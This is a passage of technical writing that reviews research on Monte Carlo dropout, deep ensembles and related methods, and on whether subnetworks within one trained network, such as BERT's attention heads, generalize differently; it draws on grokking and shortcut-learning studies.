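The location of the 1,024 points is a more serious problem. Each point is the fitted coefficients with some replaced by zero. If the two-unit network's fitted values are 2 and −1, dropout puts a quarter of the probability on each of (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, −1) and (2, −1). If there were enough data to determine both values precisely, the exact posterior would have one narrow peak. Dropout's distribution would still have four, three of them created by the zeros in the masks.

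Gal and Ghahramani describe their distribution as highly multimodal, meaning it has many peaks. Le Folgoc and colleagues call these peaks a design artefact, since they appear even if the true posterior has only one peak. When the true posterior has two peaks, dropout's peaks cannot move freely enough to match them.

The averaging claim can still hold, because a network's output can equal the mean of its subnetworks' outputs whatever the mask probabilities are. But a subnetwork's weight in that mean is not the probability that the subnetwork is right. Dropout therefore doesn't support arguments that depend on posterior weights, such as the earlier one about two hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

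### A gap in the data

Monte Carlo dropout could still be useful if its spread were reliably wider on unfamiliar inputs. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik tested this in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), using wavy curves with a single input. They trained on 15, 50 or 150 noisy points and left out all inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The dropout networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared these networks with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose posterior they sampled by simulation, without assuming it had a simple shape.

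Both comparison models had narrow 95% ranges near the data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends. Monte Carlo dropout's range had nearly the same width everywhere, for all three dataset sizes. In a test with two inputs and a hole in the middle of the data, dropout's errors were large in the hole, but its spread was no wider there than elsewhere.

For a network with one hidden layer of rectified units and dropout only on that layer, a short calculation shows why gaps are difficult. The variance of the output across masks is

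p(1 − p) · Σ vₖ²·hₖ(x)²

where hₖ(x) is the output of unit k for input x and vₖ is its outgoing weight. Each hₖ(x)² is flat at zero on one side and curves upward on the other, so the sum can never have a hump in the middle. The variance inside a gap therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at its two edges, where there are data. Beyond the data it can keep growing, which fits Gal and Ghahramani's finding that the spread of a rectified network increased when they extrapolated the carbon dioxide series.

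The networks that Djupskås and colleagues used had a second hidden layer, so this calculation does not strictly apply to them. Their comparison was also uneven, because the sampled Bayesian network used hyperbolic tangent units while the dropout networks used rectified ones. Gal and Ghahramani had already found that the choice of unit affects how the spread behaves far from the data. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method entirely would take further experiments.

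They also repeated the training with different random seeds. Each seed gave a different curve, but the spread across masks stayed flat every time. When they pooled the predictions from several seeds, the range widened in the gap and beyond the ends, much like those of the two Bayesian models, because separately trained networks agree where the data constrain them and diverge where there are no data. Pooling networks without dropout brought the shape even closer to the Bayesian one, so the useful variation came from the different training runs, not the masks.

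## Whether one network can match an ensemble of separately trained networks

Ten separately trained networks whose outputs are added together can be treated as one larger network made of ten unconnected blocks, so some single network always matches the ensemble exactly. It is less clear whether training one network can produce something as good, and how large that network has to be.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles* (2017). The members share one design and one training set, and the ensemble averages their predicted probabilities. The idea came from bagging, but resampling the data proved unnecessary and could even hurt small ensembles, as Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan recount in *Deep Ensembles* (2019). Without resampling, averaging can help only if different random starts lead to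 different functions.

### Telling two functions apart

Fort and colleagues compared networks by their predictions, because equally accurate networks may make different mistakes and networks with different weights may compute the same function.

Fort and colleagues' simplest measure is the share of inputs on which two networks choose different classes. Suppose two networks are each 90% accurate on a ten-class task, make their errors independently, and spread their wrong answers evenly. Exactly one of them is right on 18% of inputs, and they choose different wrong classes on another 0.9%, so they disagree on 18.9%. Networks that make the same mistakes disagree less. Less accurate networks can disagree on more inputs, so Fort and colleagues divide the disagreement by the error rate.

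The Jensen–Shannon divergence uses the full probabilities. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. If one network gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.37. If both networks give 0.5 and 0.5, the average prediction is the same but the divergence is zero.

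Fort and colleagues applied these measures to three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated some tests on larger datasets. Networks trained from different random starting weights disagreed with each other much more than copies saved at different points of a single training run. The starting weights contributed more to this disagreement than the order of the training examples.

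They also generated new networks from a trained one by applying dropout masks, moving its weights in random directions, and drawing weights from bell curves fitted to the weights from the last part of training. All of these networks made predictions close to the original's, even when the weights had moved a long way. Separately trained networks differed much more on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers that has none of the CIFAR-10 classes. The divergence in predictions was 0.384 between separately trained networks, 0.155 between networks reached by random steps, and 0.034 between networks drawn from the simplest bell curve.

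Stronger perturbations produced more disagreement but also made the networks less accurate. Separately trained networks disagreed a lot without losing accuracy, and their advantage grew with harder tasks and more powerful networks.

The separate runs also ended in different basins by the straight-line test. Fort and colleagues found that predictions change even along a curved path of nearly constant accuracy, so a continuous series of almost equally accurate networks can connect two quite different functions.

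### Whether the members sample a posterior

In 2020, Wilson and Izmailov argued that a deep ensemble approximates a Bayesian model average. A posterior over weights can spread probability across many basins, and a method that stays in one basin misses functions in the others that fit the data equally well. Gillis and Trappenberg list MultiSWAG, a method by the same two researchers that averages over several basins and also samples within each. Fort and colleagues found that sampling around each member of an ensemble improves on the ensemble alone, though combining the members accounts for more of the benefit than sampling around them.

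A Bayesian average weights each basin by its total posterior probability, while a deep ensemble weights it by how often training ends there. If one basin has 90% of the posterior probability and another has 10%, but training reaches each half the time, a large ensemble gives them equal weight, and nothing in the training procedure corrects this.

Long-run sampling is the most direct check. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves through the possible weight settings and, given enough time, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Izmailov and colleagues ran it on neural networks in 2021, using the whole training set at every step, which takes far too much computation for routine use. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the results as a gold standard and report that approximations requiring less computation often differ substantially from them.

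Members of a deep ensemble disagree more on unfamiliar images. This could be because the ensemble behaves like a Bayesian posterior, or because each member is less certain on those images, since members disagree more on any image they are individually unsure about. To separate these explanations, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, using ten network designs trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The extra disagreement almost vanished, whereas exact Bayesian inference, in a model simple enough to allow it, still gave more variance on unfamiliar inputs.

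They conclude that the members are not true samples from a posterior, but that an ensemble could still be a biased approximation to a Bayesian average. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) goes further, arguing that ensembles perform exact posterior averaging under empirical Bayes, which uses the data to choose the prior. A prior chosen this way may favor whichever networks training happened to find. An exact match is much easier to achieve with such a prior than with one fixed in advance.

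### Ensembles built inside one network

A deep ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as one network. BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, is meant to provide the same benefit with a single set of weights. Each member has its own multipliers for the inputs and outputs of every layer, and all members share everything else. A layer with p inputs and q outputs needs only p + q extra numbers per member (*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, 2026). For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that is 2,000 extra numbers instead of a million.

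The saving limits how the members can differ. Suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and four shared weights, all equal to 1. If a member has output multipliers 1 and 2 and input multipliers 1 and 3, its weights are 1 and 3 in the first row and 2 and 6 in the second. The multipliers can't change just one of the four weights, because changing any multiplier affects two of them.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, prove that the sets of weights available to BatchEnsemble are a vanishingly small part of those available to separate networks. Networks restricted in this way can still compute very different functions, so Zamyatin and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how much the members' predictions diverged on ordinary test images, heavily corrupted ones, and SVHN.

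| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Divergence, ordinary images | Divergence, corrupted images | Divergence, SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 94.1% | none | none | none |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |

Dropout's subnetworks differ roughly half as much as separately trained networks do, while BatchEnsemble's members hardly differ. In a smaller network trained on MNIST, Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members had almost identical weights and almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar images.

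Wen and colleagues reported much better results for BatchEnsemble, but their networks were wider and deeper and trained for 250 to 375 passes through the data, compared with 75 here. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to this difference in scale and leave open whether larger networks would have more varied members. Sharing most of the weights may not always be so limiting. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Türkoğlu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that matches the quality of a deep ensemble for large pretrained models while adding less than 1% to the number of parameters. But good uncertainty estimates don't by themselves establish that the members are very different functions.

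Havasi and colleagues made the members independent by design in *Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction* (2021). Their multi-input multi-output network, or MIMO, takes several images at once and has a separate output for each. During training the images are unrelated, and each output must classify its own image. The other images don't help with this, so training favors a separate subnetwork for each input. At test time every input receives the same image, and the prediction is the average of the outputs.

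The averaging claim is true of MIMO, at least for its outputs, because each subnetwork was trained with its own inputs and its own loss. An ordinary network has one input and one loss, so MIMO is evidence that a network has room for several sub-models, but not that networks are usually divided this way.

Residual networks, such as the ResNets above, can be seen as ensembles because each block adds its output to its input. Two blocks f and g turn an input x into x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)). If g were linear, this would split into four separate paths, x, f(x), g(x) and g(f(x)), and n linear blocks would give 2^n paths. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) argued that these paths act like an ensemble in which short paths contribute the most. Deleting a single block from a trained network usually did little damage, which fits this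 view because many paths remain. But real blocks are not linear, so the output is not a sum over paths. The deletion result may also have another explanation, since blocks that each make a small correction would be easy to delete too. Transformers also add each layer's output to a running total, so the same argument and objections apply to them.

### Ten networks trained apart or together

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, tested the single network made of unconnected blocks. They trained ten networks separately and averaged their outputs. They also trained the sum of ten such networks from the start, with one loss for the whole sum. Both versions have the same number of weights and can represent the same functions, so only the training differs. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small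 photographs in 100 classes.

| Network | One network | Ten trained separately, then averaged | Ten trained as one sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 73.18% |
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 68.88% |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.01% | 81.48% | 72.99% |

In all three cases, the jointly trained sum did worse than one of its blocks trained alone. For the much wider ResNet-28-10, memory limits restricted the sum to four networks. Its accuracy was 81.83%, barely above the 81.51% of one network and well below the 84.69% of an ensemble of ten separately trained networks.

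Every network fitted the training images almost perfectly, and test accuracy typically varied by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points between runs, so the ensemble is not compensating for training runs that went wrong.

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the gain to the features each network learns. A photograph of a car usually shows wheels, windows and headlights, and any one of these is enough to identify the car. Their simplified model has two classes with two features each. Both features of the correct class are present in 80% of examples, only the first in 10%, and only the second in 10%.

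A network that learns one feature per class can classify 90% of the training examples. Once it classifies them confidently, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Too few examples remain for the network to learn the other feature, so it memorizes them instead. It ends up with 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data.

The feature a network learns for a given class depends on its random starting weights. If both features are equally likely, ten separately trained networks will all learn the same one only about once in 500 times. Their average can therefore use both features and classifies nearly everything correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data with this structure.

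The same explanation fits the poor result for joint training. Ten blocks trained with one loss all learn from the same errors. Once some blocks have learned a feature that classifies most examples correctly, the gradient shrinks for every block, including those that might have learned something else. This would explain why the sum of the blocks gains little over one network, but not why it does worse.

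Other experiments support the idea that networks can use different features of the data to reach the right answer. Allen-Zhu and Li trained new networks on the internal signals of an already trained one, and gave some of them only an eighth of those signals. In one comparison, the accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, while that of ensembles fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. On artificial data drawn from bell curves, which has no such redundancy, ensembles generally did no better than single networks. Microsoft Research adds in a summary of the work that ensembles of 100 networks typically do no better than ensembles of ten, as one would expect if the number of useful features is limited.

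A single network can learn more of these features from better training targets. In knowledge distillation, a new network trains to reproduce an ensemble's probabilities instead of the correct labels. The ensemble may give a car a 10% probability of being a cat because its headlights resemble a cat's eyes. A network that recognizes cars only by their wheels cannot reproduce that figure, so it has to learn about headlights. A ResNet-28-2 trained this way reached 79.03% accuracy, closing more than half the gap between a single network and the ensemble of ten. The original network therefore had enough capacity to do better, but training on the correct labels did not require it to learn the additional features.

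### An equality for models with fixed features

The strongest argument that ensembles and single networks are equivalent concerns random-feature models. A random-feature model is a network with one hidden layer in which training adjusts only the output weights. The hidden units, called features, keep their random starting weights. The tangent-space approximation also produces a model with fixed features.

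If a model has more features than training examples, many choices of output weights fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) prove that an average of infinitely many such models, each with its own random features, gives the same prediction for every input as one model with infinitely many features.

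The theorem applies to regression with squared error and no penalty on the weights. The features must not take extreme values too often, and any set with at least as many features as there are training examples must be able to fit every possible set of training targets. Rectified units can fail this last condition, but smooth approximations to them meet it.

In their proof, Dern and colleagues split each feature's value on a new input into the best linear prediction from that feature's values on the training inputs, and a remainder. Because every model fits the training data perfectly, the predictable part contributes the same amount to every model's output, and that amount is what the infinitely wide model predicts. The models therefore differ only through the remainders, which Dern and colleagues argue cancel out on average because they are uncorrelated with the training values.

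A small example shows that zero correlation is not quite enough for this. Suppose there is one training example, with target y, and each model has two features. Each feature equals 1 or 2 with equal probability on the training input and always equals 1 on the new input. These features satisfy the stated conditions.

| Features on the training input | Probability | Prediction for the new input |
| --- | --- | --- |
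| 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 1.0y |
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.6y |
| 2 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.5y |

The average of these models is 0.675y, while the infinitely wide model predicts 0.6y. With ten features per model instead of two, the average is about 0.61y. The equality is exact if the remainders have mean zero and are independent of the training values, as they are for features drawn from a Gaussian process. Otherwise it is an approximation that improves as the models get wider.

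With six training examples and 200 rectified features per model, Dern and colleagues could see no difference between an average of 10,000 models and a single infinitely wide model. Differences appeared when the models had only slightly more features than examples. They attribute these to numerical instability, but the example above also gives reason to expect a real gap when models are this narrow.

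In practice the choice is between, say, ten models with 200 features each and one model with 2,000. Dern and colleagues bound the difference between the two, but the bound includes a term that doesn't shrink as the models grow. Their simulations are more informative, and show that the two options had nearly the same error on new data.

The result also changes what disagreement between members means. If the members' average equals the infinitely wide model's prediction, their variance is the average squared distance between one member's prediction and that model's. The variance then measures how much a prediction would change if the model were larger, which need not reflect a shortage of data. For Gaussian features, the variance is proportional to a Bayesian measure of uncertainty. For rectified features, Dern and colleagues found that the two could vary quite differently across inputs.

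### How far trained networks follow

The theorem does not cover networks that learn their features, but some of them behave similarly. Dern and colleagues trained three-layer networks to predict Californian house prices from 12,000 examples. Once the ensemble members were large enough to fit the training data, a large ensemble and a single large network gave similar predictions and had about the same error for the same total number of weights. Contrary to the theory, two large ensembles agreed with each other more closely than two large single networks did, perhaps because large networks are less stable to train.

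Abe and colleagues had already found a close match in image classifiers. They used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. As with the loss of dropout's subnetworks, the combined prediction's score is lower than the members' average score by exactly the amount they disagree. For the Brier score, that disagreement is the variance among the members' predictions. But a larger single network might improve the score by as much.

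An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single WideResNet-18-4, which is four times as wide as a ResNet-18, both scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on a newer set of similar images. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their gains was 0.81 on the original test images and 0.76 on the newer ones, about as high as the correlation between two ensembles or two single networks of matching accuracy.

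Ensembles were no more robust than single networks with the same accuracy on familiar images. Across 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, accuracy on familiar images largely predicted accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Deep ensembles followed the same trend, as did Monte Carlo dropout, BatchEnsemble and MIMO. Ensembling improved accuracy on unfamiliar images, but only by as much as the improvement on familiar images would predict.

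These findings seem to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's, whose single networks fell well short of the ensemble. One reason is that Dern and colleagues' theorem assumes fixed features. When Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with fixed features, joint training did better than averaging. On CIFAR-10, one such model reached 66.68% accuracy, an average of ten reached 70.54%, and ten trained jointly as a sum reached 72.86%. Combining models that cannot learn new features gives them more features to use, and joint training can choose the best combination. Ordinary networks can all learn the same features, so combining them adds little unless separate training leads them to learn different ones.

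The other reason is that Abe and colleagues compared the ensemble with one wide network whose parts are all connected, rather than with a row of unconnected blocks. This difference had a large effect in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on CIFAR-100, where a single ResNet-28-10 reached 81.51% accuracy, but ten ResNet-28-2 networks trained as one sum reached only 73.18%. An ensemble of ten separately trained ResNet-28-2 networks reached 81.13%, slightly less than the single wide network. However, the wide network has roughly 25 times as many weights as each narrow one, because it is five times as wide, so it is also larger than the whole ensemble.

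This is slightly at odds with the explanation by features, which holds that a narrow network already has enough capacity to learn more features but that training doesn't require it to. Greater width evidently helps too, but separate training still has an advantage, since averaging ten ResNet-28-10 networks added another three points.

A wide network that performs as well as an ensemble need not contain anything like the ensemble's members. Abe and colleagues found that wide networks matched the performance of ensembles of separately trained narrow networks, but they did not compare the wide networks with their own subnetworks. The ResNet-28-2 that was trained by distillation to imitate ten networks has only as many weights as one of them, so it cannot hold separate copies of all ten. It still recovers more than half of the ensemble's gain.

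## Whether subnetworks of one network generalize differently

A direct way to test whether a trained network holds several models is to cut subnetworks out of it and compare how they handle unfamiliar inputs. The network's performance alone does not show this. Two sub-models with different goals would have to agree, at least roughly, on the training data and disagree somewhere else. This disagreement is not hard to measure, unlike the goals themselves. If subnetworks never disagreed in this way, there would be little point in asking whether their goals differ.

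### Separate models with the same test score

Separately trained models can agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early Transformer language model, 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. The training data was MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT, and only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final classifying layer varied.

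All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-back MNLI pairs, and two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on simple rules of thumb. Under one such rule, lexical overlap, a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words, so "the doctor visited the lawyer" would wrongly imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs where this rule gives the wrong answer, the models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On the simplest of these pairs, which swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

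The models that scored near 50% on HANS were not guessing, even though guessing would also score 50%. Every model got at least 94% right on four of the five kinds of pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer. On pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer, a score near zero therefore means that a model almost always follows the rule, and a score of 55% means that it goes against the rule about half the time.

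Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, connected these differences to basins. They compared the five of McCoy and colleagues' models that did best on the overlap pairs with the five that did worst. On ordinary MNLI examples, they found high loss barriers between the two groups, but models within each group were well connected. When they sorted all the models into two basins, a model's basin predicted its HANS accuracy much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. Models in the larger basin were sensitive to syntax, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Models trained on a second task also fell into distinct basins, and those deep inside one settled more firmly there as training continued.

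Networks that behaved differently were in different basins, as with the members of deep ensembles. A trained network has only one setting of its weights, so it is in only one basin. These results therefore do not show whether one network can contain both strategies.

### Pruning one model twelve times

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for different strategies inside a single model. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and, separately, on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions have the same meaning. They took unfamiliar examples for MNLI from HANS and those for QQP from PAWS-QQP, which pairs questions such as "How are noble gases stable?" and "How are stable gases noble?"

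BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a feed-forward part. An attention head passes information between words, and the feed-forward part processes each word separately. The mask had 156 entries, one for every head and every feed-forward part. Bhaskar and colleagues froze the fine-tuned weights and used gradient descent to adjust the mask, so as to switch off a set share of the parts while keeping the subnetwork's predictions close to the full model's. A switched-off part contributed its average output over the training data instead of zero. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds. The search never switched off a feed-forward part, so the subnetworks differed only in their heads.

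With half of the parts switched off, all twelve MNLI subnetworks stayed within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on familiar pairs. But on one kind of HANS pair their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. These pairs test whether a model wrongly treats a condition as a fact, for example by concluding from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the actor ran. The subnetworks also had different strengths:

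| Model | Swapped subject and object | Sentences with "if" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| Subnetwork 5 | 19.5% | 50.2% |
| Subnetwork 8 | 41.4% | 18.0% |

With 70% of the parts switched off, accuracy on familiar pairs was still around 75%, but nearly every subnetwork failed on almost every kind of HANS pair. On both tasks, no subnetwork with more than 30% of the model's parts switched off generalized as well as the full model.

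Subnetworks of one model can therefore agree on familiar data and differ widely on other data. These results show that subnetworks with these behaviors can be extracted from the model, but they don't show whether the full model was using any of them.

### What pruning can create

A mask in a trained network can create behavior that the full model lacks, as a supermask can in an untrained one. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended Pensia and colleagues' theorem about random networks to Transformers, showing that a large enough random Transformer very probably contains a subnetwork that approximates a given smaller one. They also proved that pruning the same random network can produce two Transformers that compute different functions but match exactly in any one weight matrix an investigator chooses to inspect. The masks in these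 proofs remove single weights, so if a mask of this kind brings out some behavior in a trained model, the behavior may come from the mask.

This complicates research on bias, where a classifier is called biased if it relies on a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer in the training data. Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, report that an ordinary biased classifier typically contains an unbiased subnetwork that works without further training. But Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, had pointed out that most of the evidence for such subnetworks came from searches guided by unbiased examples. Those examples could have supplied information that the trained network lacked. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) describes a search that needs no unbiased training data, so a successful result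 is better evidence about the original network. Learning the mask is still a kind of training, though, and could itself add information that the network lacked. The same doubt applies to masks that bring out different personas in a language model.

Bhaskar and colleagues removed whole heads partly for this reason. A mask with 156 entries gives far less freedom to create new behavior than a mask over BERT's roughly 110 million weights. But even their masks changed the model's behavior rather than just revealing what was already there. Subnetwork 5 got 50.2% of the "if" sentences right, compared with 33.0% for the full model. On these test pairs the second sentence never follows from the first, so pruning could raise the score just by making the model less likely to judge that any sentence follows from another.

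A better check is to remove a part from the intact network and see what the network can no longer do. If the network relies on the part, its behavior should change in the way the explanation predicts. Removing a circuit that exists only under a mask should have no such effect.

### Grokking as competition

One explanation for the twelve subnetworks is that a model begins with several competing solutions and eventually ends up with one. This idea comes from research on grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data, then, after much more training, suddenly gets the new data right.

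Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied grokking in a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 rectified units. Each input was a list of 40 values, each 1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of the values at three fixed positions, which the network had to learn from 1,000 examples. To find the units that controlled its predictions, Merrill and colleagues removed as many units as they could without changing any prediction, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights.

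When the network began to generalize, the number of units it needed fell by orders of magnitude. In five training runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units. A standard way to compute the product of three two-valued inputs uses eight units, one for each combination, and the researchers worked out a version that uses six. They therefore suspect that the networks had learned something similar.

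The units in the final subnetwork had weights of about the same average size as the rest until shortly before the transition. Then their weights grew rapidly while those of the other units shrank. By the end, these few units alone reproduced the full network's answers on the test set. The other units, which had dominated earlier, no longer could when the small subnetwork was removed, which is a version of the check described above.

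This fits the idea of competition well. Two largely separate groups of units made the same predictions on the training data but different ones on new data. As in the coin example, the training data alone gave no reason to prefer either one. Merrill and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which kept shrinking the weights after the training error was close to zero. Two solutions that fit the training data equally well therefore need not stay balanced, because the training method can favor one for other reasons.

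However, the small group was largely inactive while the large one determined the predictions, and the large one faded after the transition, so the final network was not an average of two working models. The experiment also doesn't support the idea that the units that took over were selected from the start, at least by weight size, since their weights were not larger early in training.

A network also does not divide neatly into a memorizing part and a generalizing part. Merrill and colleagues trained a small Transformer on addition and found that it could answer some unseen sums before grokking. The share it got right matched the share that were memorized sums with the two numbers swapped. Before grokking, the network had already learned that the order of the numbers does not matter.

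### A shared core in BERT

BERT seemed likely to show the same kind of competition between subnetworks, because its accuracy on sentence pairs like those in its training data levels off early in fine-tuning, while its accuracy on HANS starts to rise much later. If competing subnetworks caused this delay, those that generalized should use different attention heads from those that did not. The model should also need fewer parts once the generalizing subnetwork dominated.

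Bhaskar and colleagues found that nine heads appeared in every MNLI subnetwork, including the ones that did not generalize at all. If twelve subnetworks each kept a random 30% of the 144 heads, they would all share about 0.00008 heads on average (144 × 0.3¹²). More overlap than this is unsurprising, because all the subnetworks had to perform the same task, but fully separate competing subnetworks would have had no heads in common. The same nine heads also appeared in the subnetworks of the model just before it began to generalize.

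The model also came to need more parts instead of fewer. Bhaskar and colleagues defined effective size as the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy is within 3 points of the full model's. During fine-tuning, effective size stayed roughly constant on familiar data but rose steeply on unfamiliar data as the model generalized. Some of this rise comes from the measure itself, because a small subnetwork can easily match the accuracy of a model that gets nearly every HANS pair wrong. Merrill and colleagues instead required the subnetwork to give the same answer as the full network on every input, and by that measure their network was already large before it generalized. The shared heads are therefore stronger evidence against competition than the growth in effective size.

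The most informative experiment removed the shared heads from the intact model. Four of the nine mainly link words that occur in both sentences, which a model needs to do to judge by word overlap. If these heads belonged to a solution that competes with the generalizing one, removing them should have improved accuracy on HANS.

| Removed from the full model | MNLI | Swapped subject and object | Sentences with "if" |
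| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| One head outside the nine (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 33.5% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% |
| Three of the nine heads | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |

Removing a single attention head almost halved the model's accuracy on swapped sentences but barely changed its accuracy on MNLI. Removing three heads together lowered accuracy on swapped sentences from 86.7% to 3.6%, a drop of 83.1 points. Removing the same three one at a time lowered it by 16.4, 18.1 and 41.3 points, which add up to 75.8.

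Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core. They conclude that the model first learns simple features such as word overlap and then learns to generalize by adding heads that use those features. This makes sense for sentences with swapped nouns, because a model has to find the doctor and the lawyer in each sentence before it can notice that they have changed places. The later heads can't make that comparison without the heads that match the words.

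The twelve subnetworks would then differ because each mask kept, by chance, different additions to the same core. A part that would be a poor model alone is also a component of the better model, so deleting that part does not leave the better model intact. One exception is that removing head 10 of layer 10 improved accuracy on the "if" sentences by 8 points, though that could again reflect a general tendency to accept fewer inferences.

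The results for QQP are similar but weaker. Eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, and five of them were also among the nine for MNLI. Removing head 0 of layer 4 cut accuracy on PAWS-QQP from 14.8% to 3.3%, but at 14.8% the full model had hardly generalized anyway. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, two other early language models, though GPT-2 showed some differences they could not explain. They warn that models with 7 billion or more weights may generalize differently, and today's leading models are much larger than the ones they tested.

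### Shortcuts with units of their own

Separate subnetworks seem more likely when the shortcut doesn't help the network find the right answer. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks with 100 hidden units on lists of values, each again either 1 or −1. In one experiment, the right answer was the product of ten of these values. The shortcut was the product of four others, which matched the right answer in 90% of the examples.

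Late in training, the hidden units fell into two groups, one with large weights on the shortcut's inputs and the other with large weights on the inputs that determine the right answer. The network learned the correct rule, but the shortcut units remained.

A simplified model that Qiu and colleagues analyze helps to explain why. Suppose the units for the correct rule always add c to the logit of the right answer. The shortcut units add s when the shortcut is right and subtract s when it is wrong. The average loss is then

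−0.9·log σ(c + s) − 0.1·log σ(c − s)

where σ is the sigmoid function. Before the network has learned the correct rule, c is 0 and the best value of s is log 9, or about 2.2. As c grows, the best s falls, but it levels off at half that value, about 1.1. (Qiu and colleagues write that it goes to zero in the limit, but setting the derivative to zero gives 1.1.) The shortcut makes the network more confident in the right answer nine times out of ten, so training has a reason to keep it.

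If c is 10, a shortcut of this strength never changes the network's answer. The network still contains two parts that generalize differently, and its logit is the sum of their contributions. Accuracy tests on similar data would not reveal the weaker part, but it could matter on an unfamiliar input that the units for the correct rule barely respond to.

Qiu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of the intact network on balanced data, in which the shortcut is right only half the time. The network became more accurate, mainly because retraining lowered the weights on the shortcut units relative to the others. Reducing the shortcut's influence therefore helped here, but removing the overlap heads from BERT did harm. They found signs of a similar division in networks trained on images. However, they acknowledge that their artificial data keep the two features completely separate, and that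 it would be hard to prove that the two groups of units stay separate throughout training.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, report a division of this kind on Colored-MNIST. The task is to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9, and the digit's color, red or green, matches the label 90% of the time. They trained a network and froze everything except its final layer. Then they retrained that layer twice, once to classify the digits and once to classify the colors, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Of the 32 units in the last hidden layer, the digit classifier used three and the color classifier used a different one.

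This is weak evidence for separate subnetworks. The penalty favors solutions that use few units, and if one task used three random units out of 32 and the other used one, there would be a 91% chance of no overlap. The units could also depend on the same earlier layers. And retraining the final layer shows what information is available in the units, not how the original network used it. Li and colleagues' theory of how training strengthens one subnetwork or the other does not provide the missing evidence, because it assumes that the two are separate.

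The theory predicts that computing each update from the whole training set favors the color shortcut, while using small batches favors the digits. The experiment only partly supports this. The network trained on the whole set at once scored 97.1% on ordinary test images, and the one trained with small batches scored 98.1%. Color alone would give about 90%, so both networks must have relied considerably on the digits.

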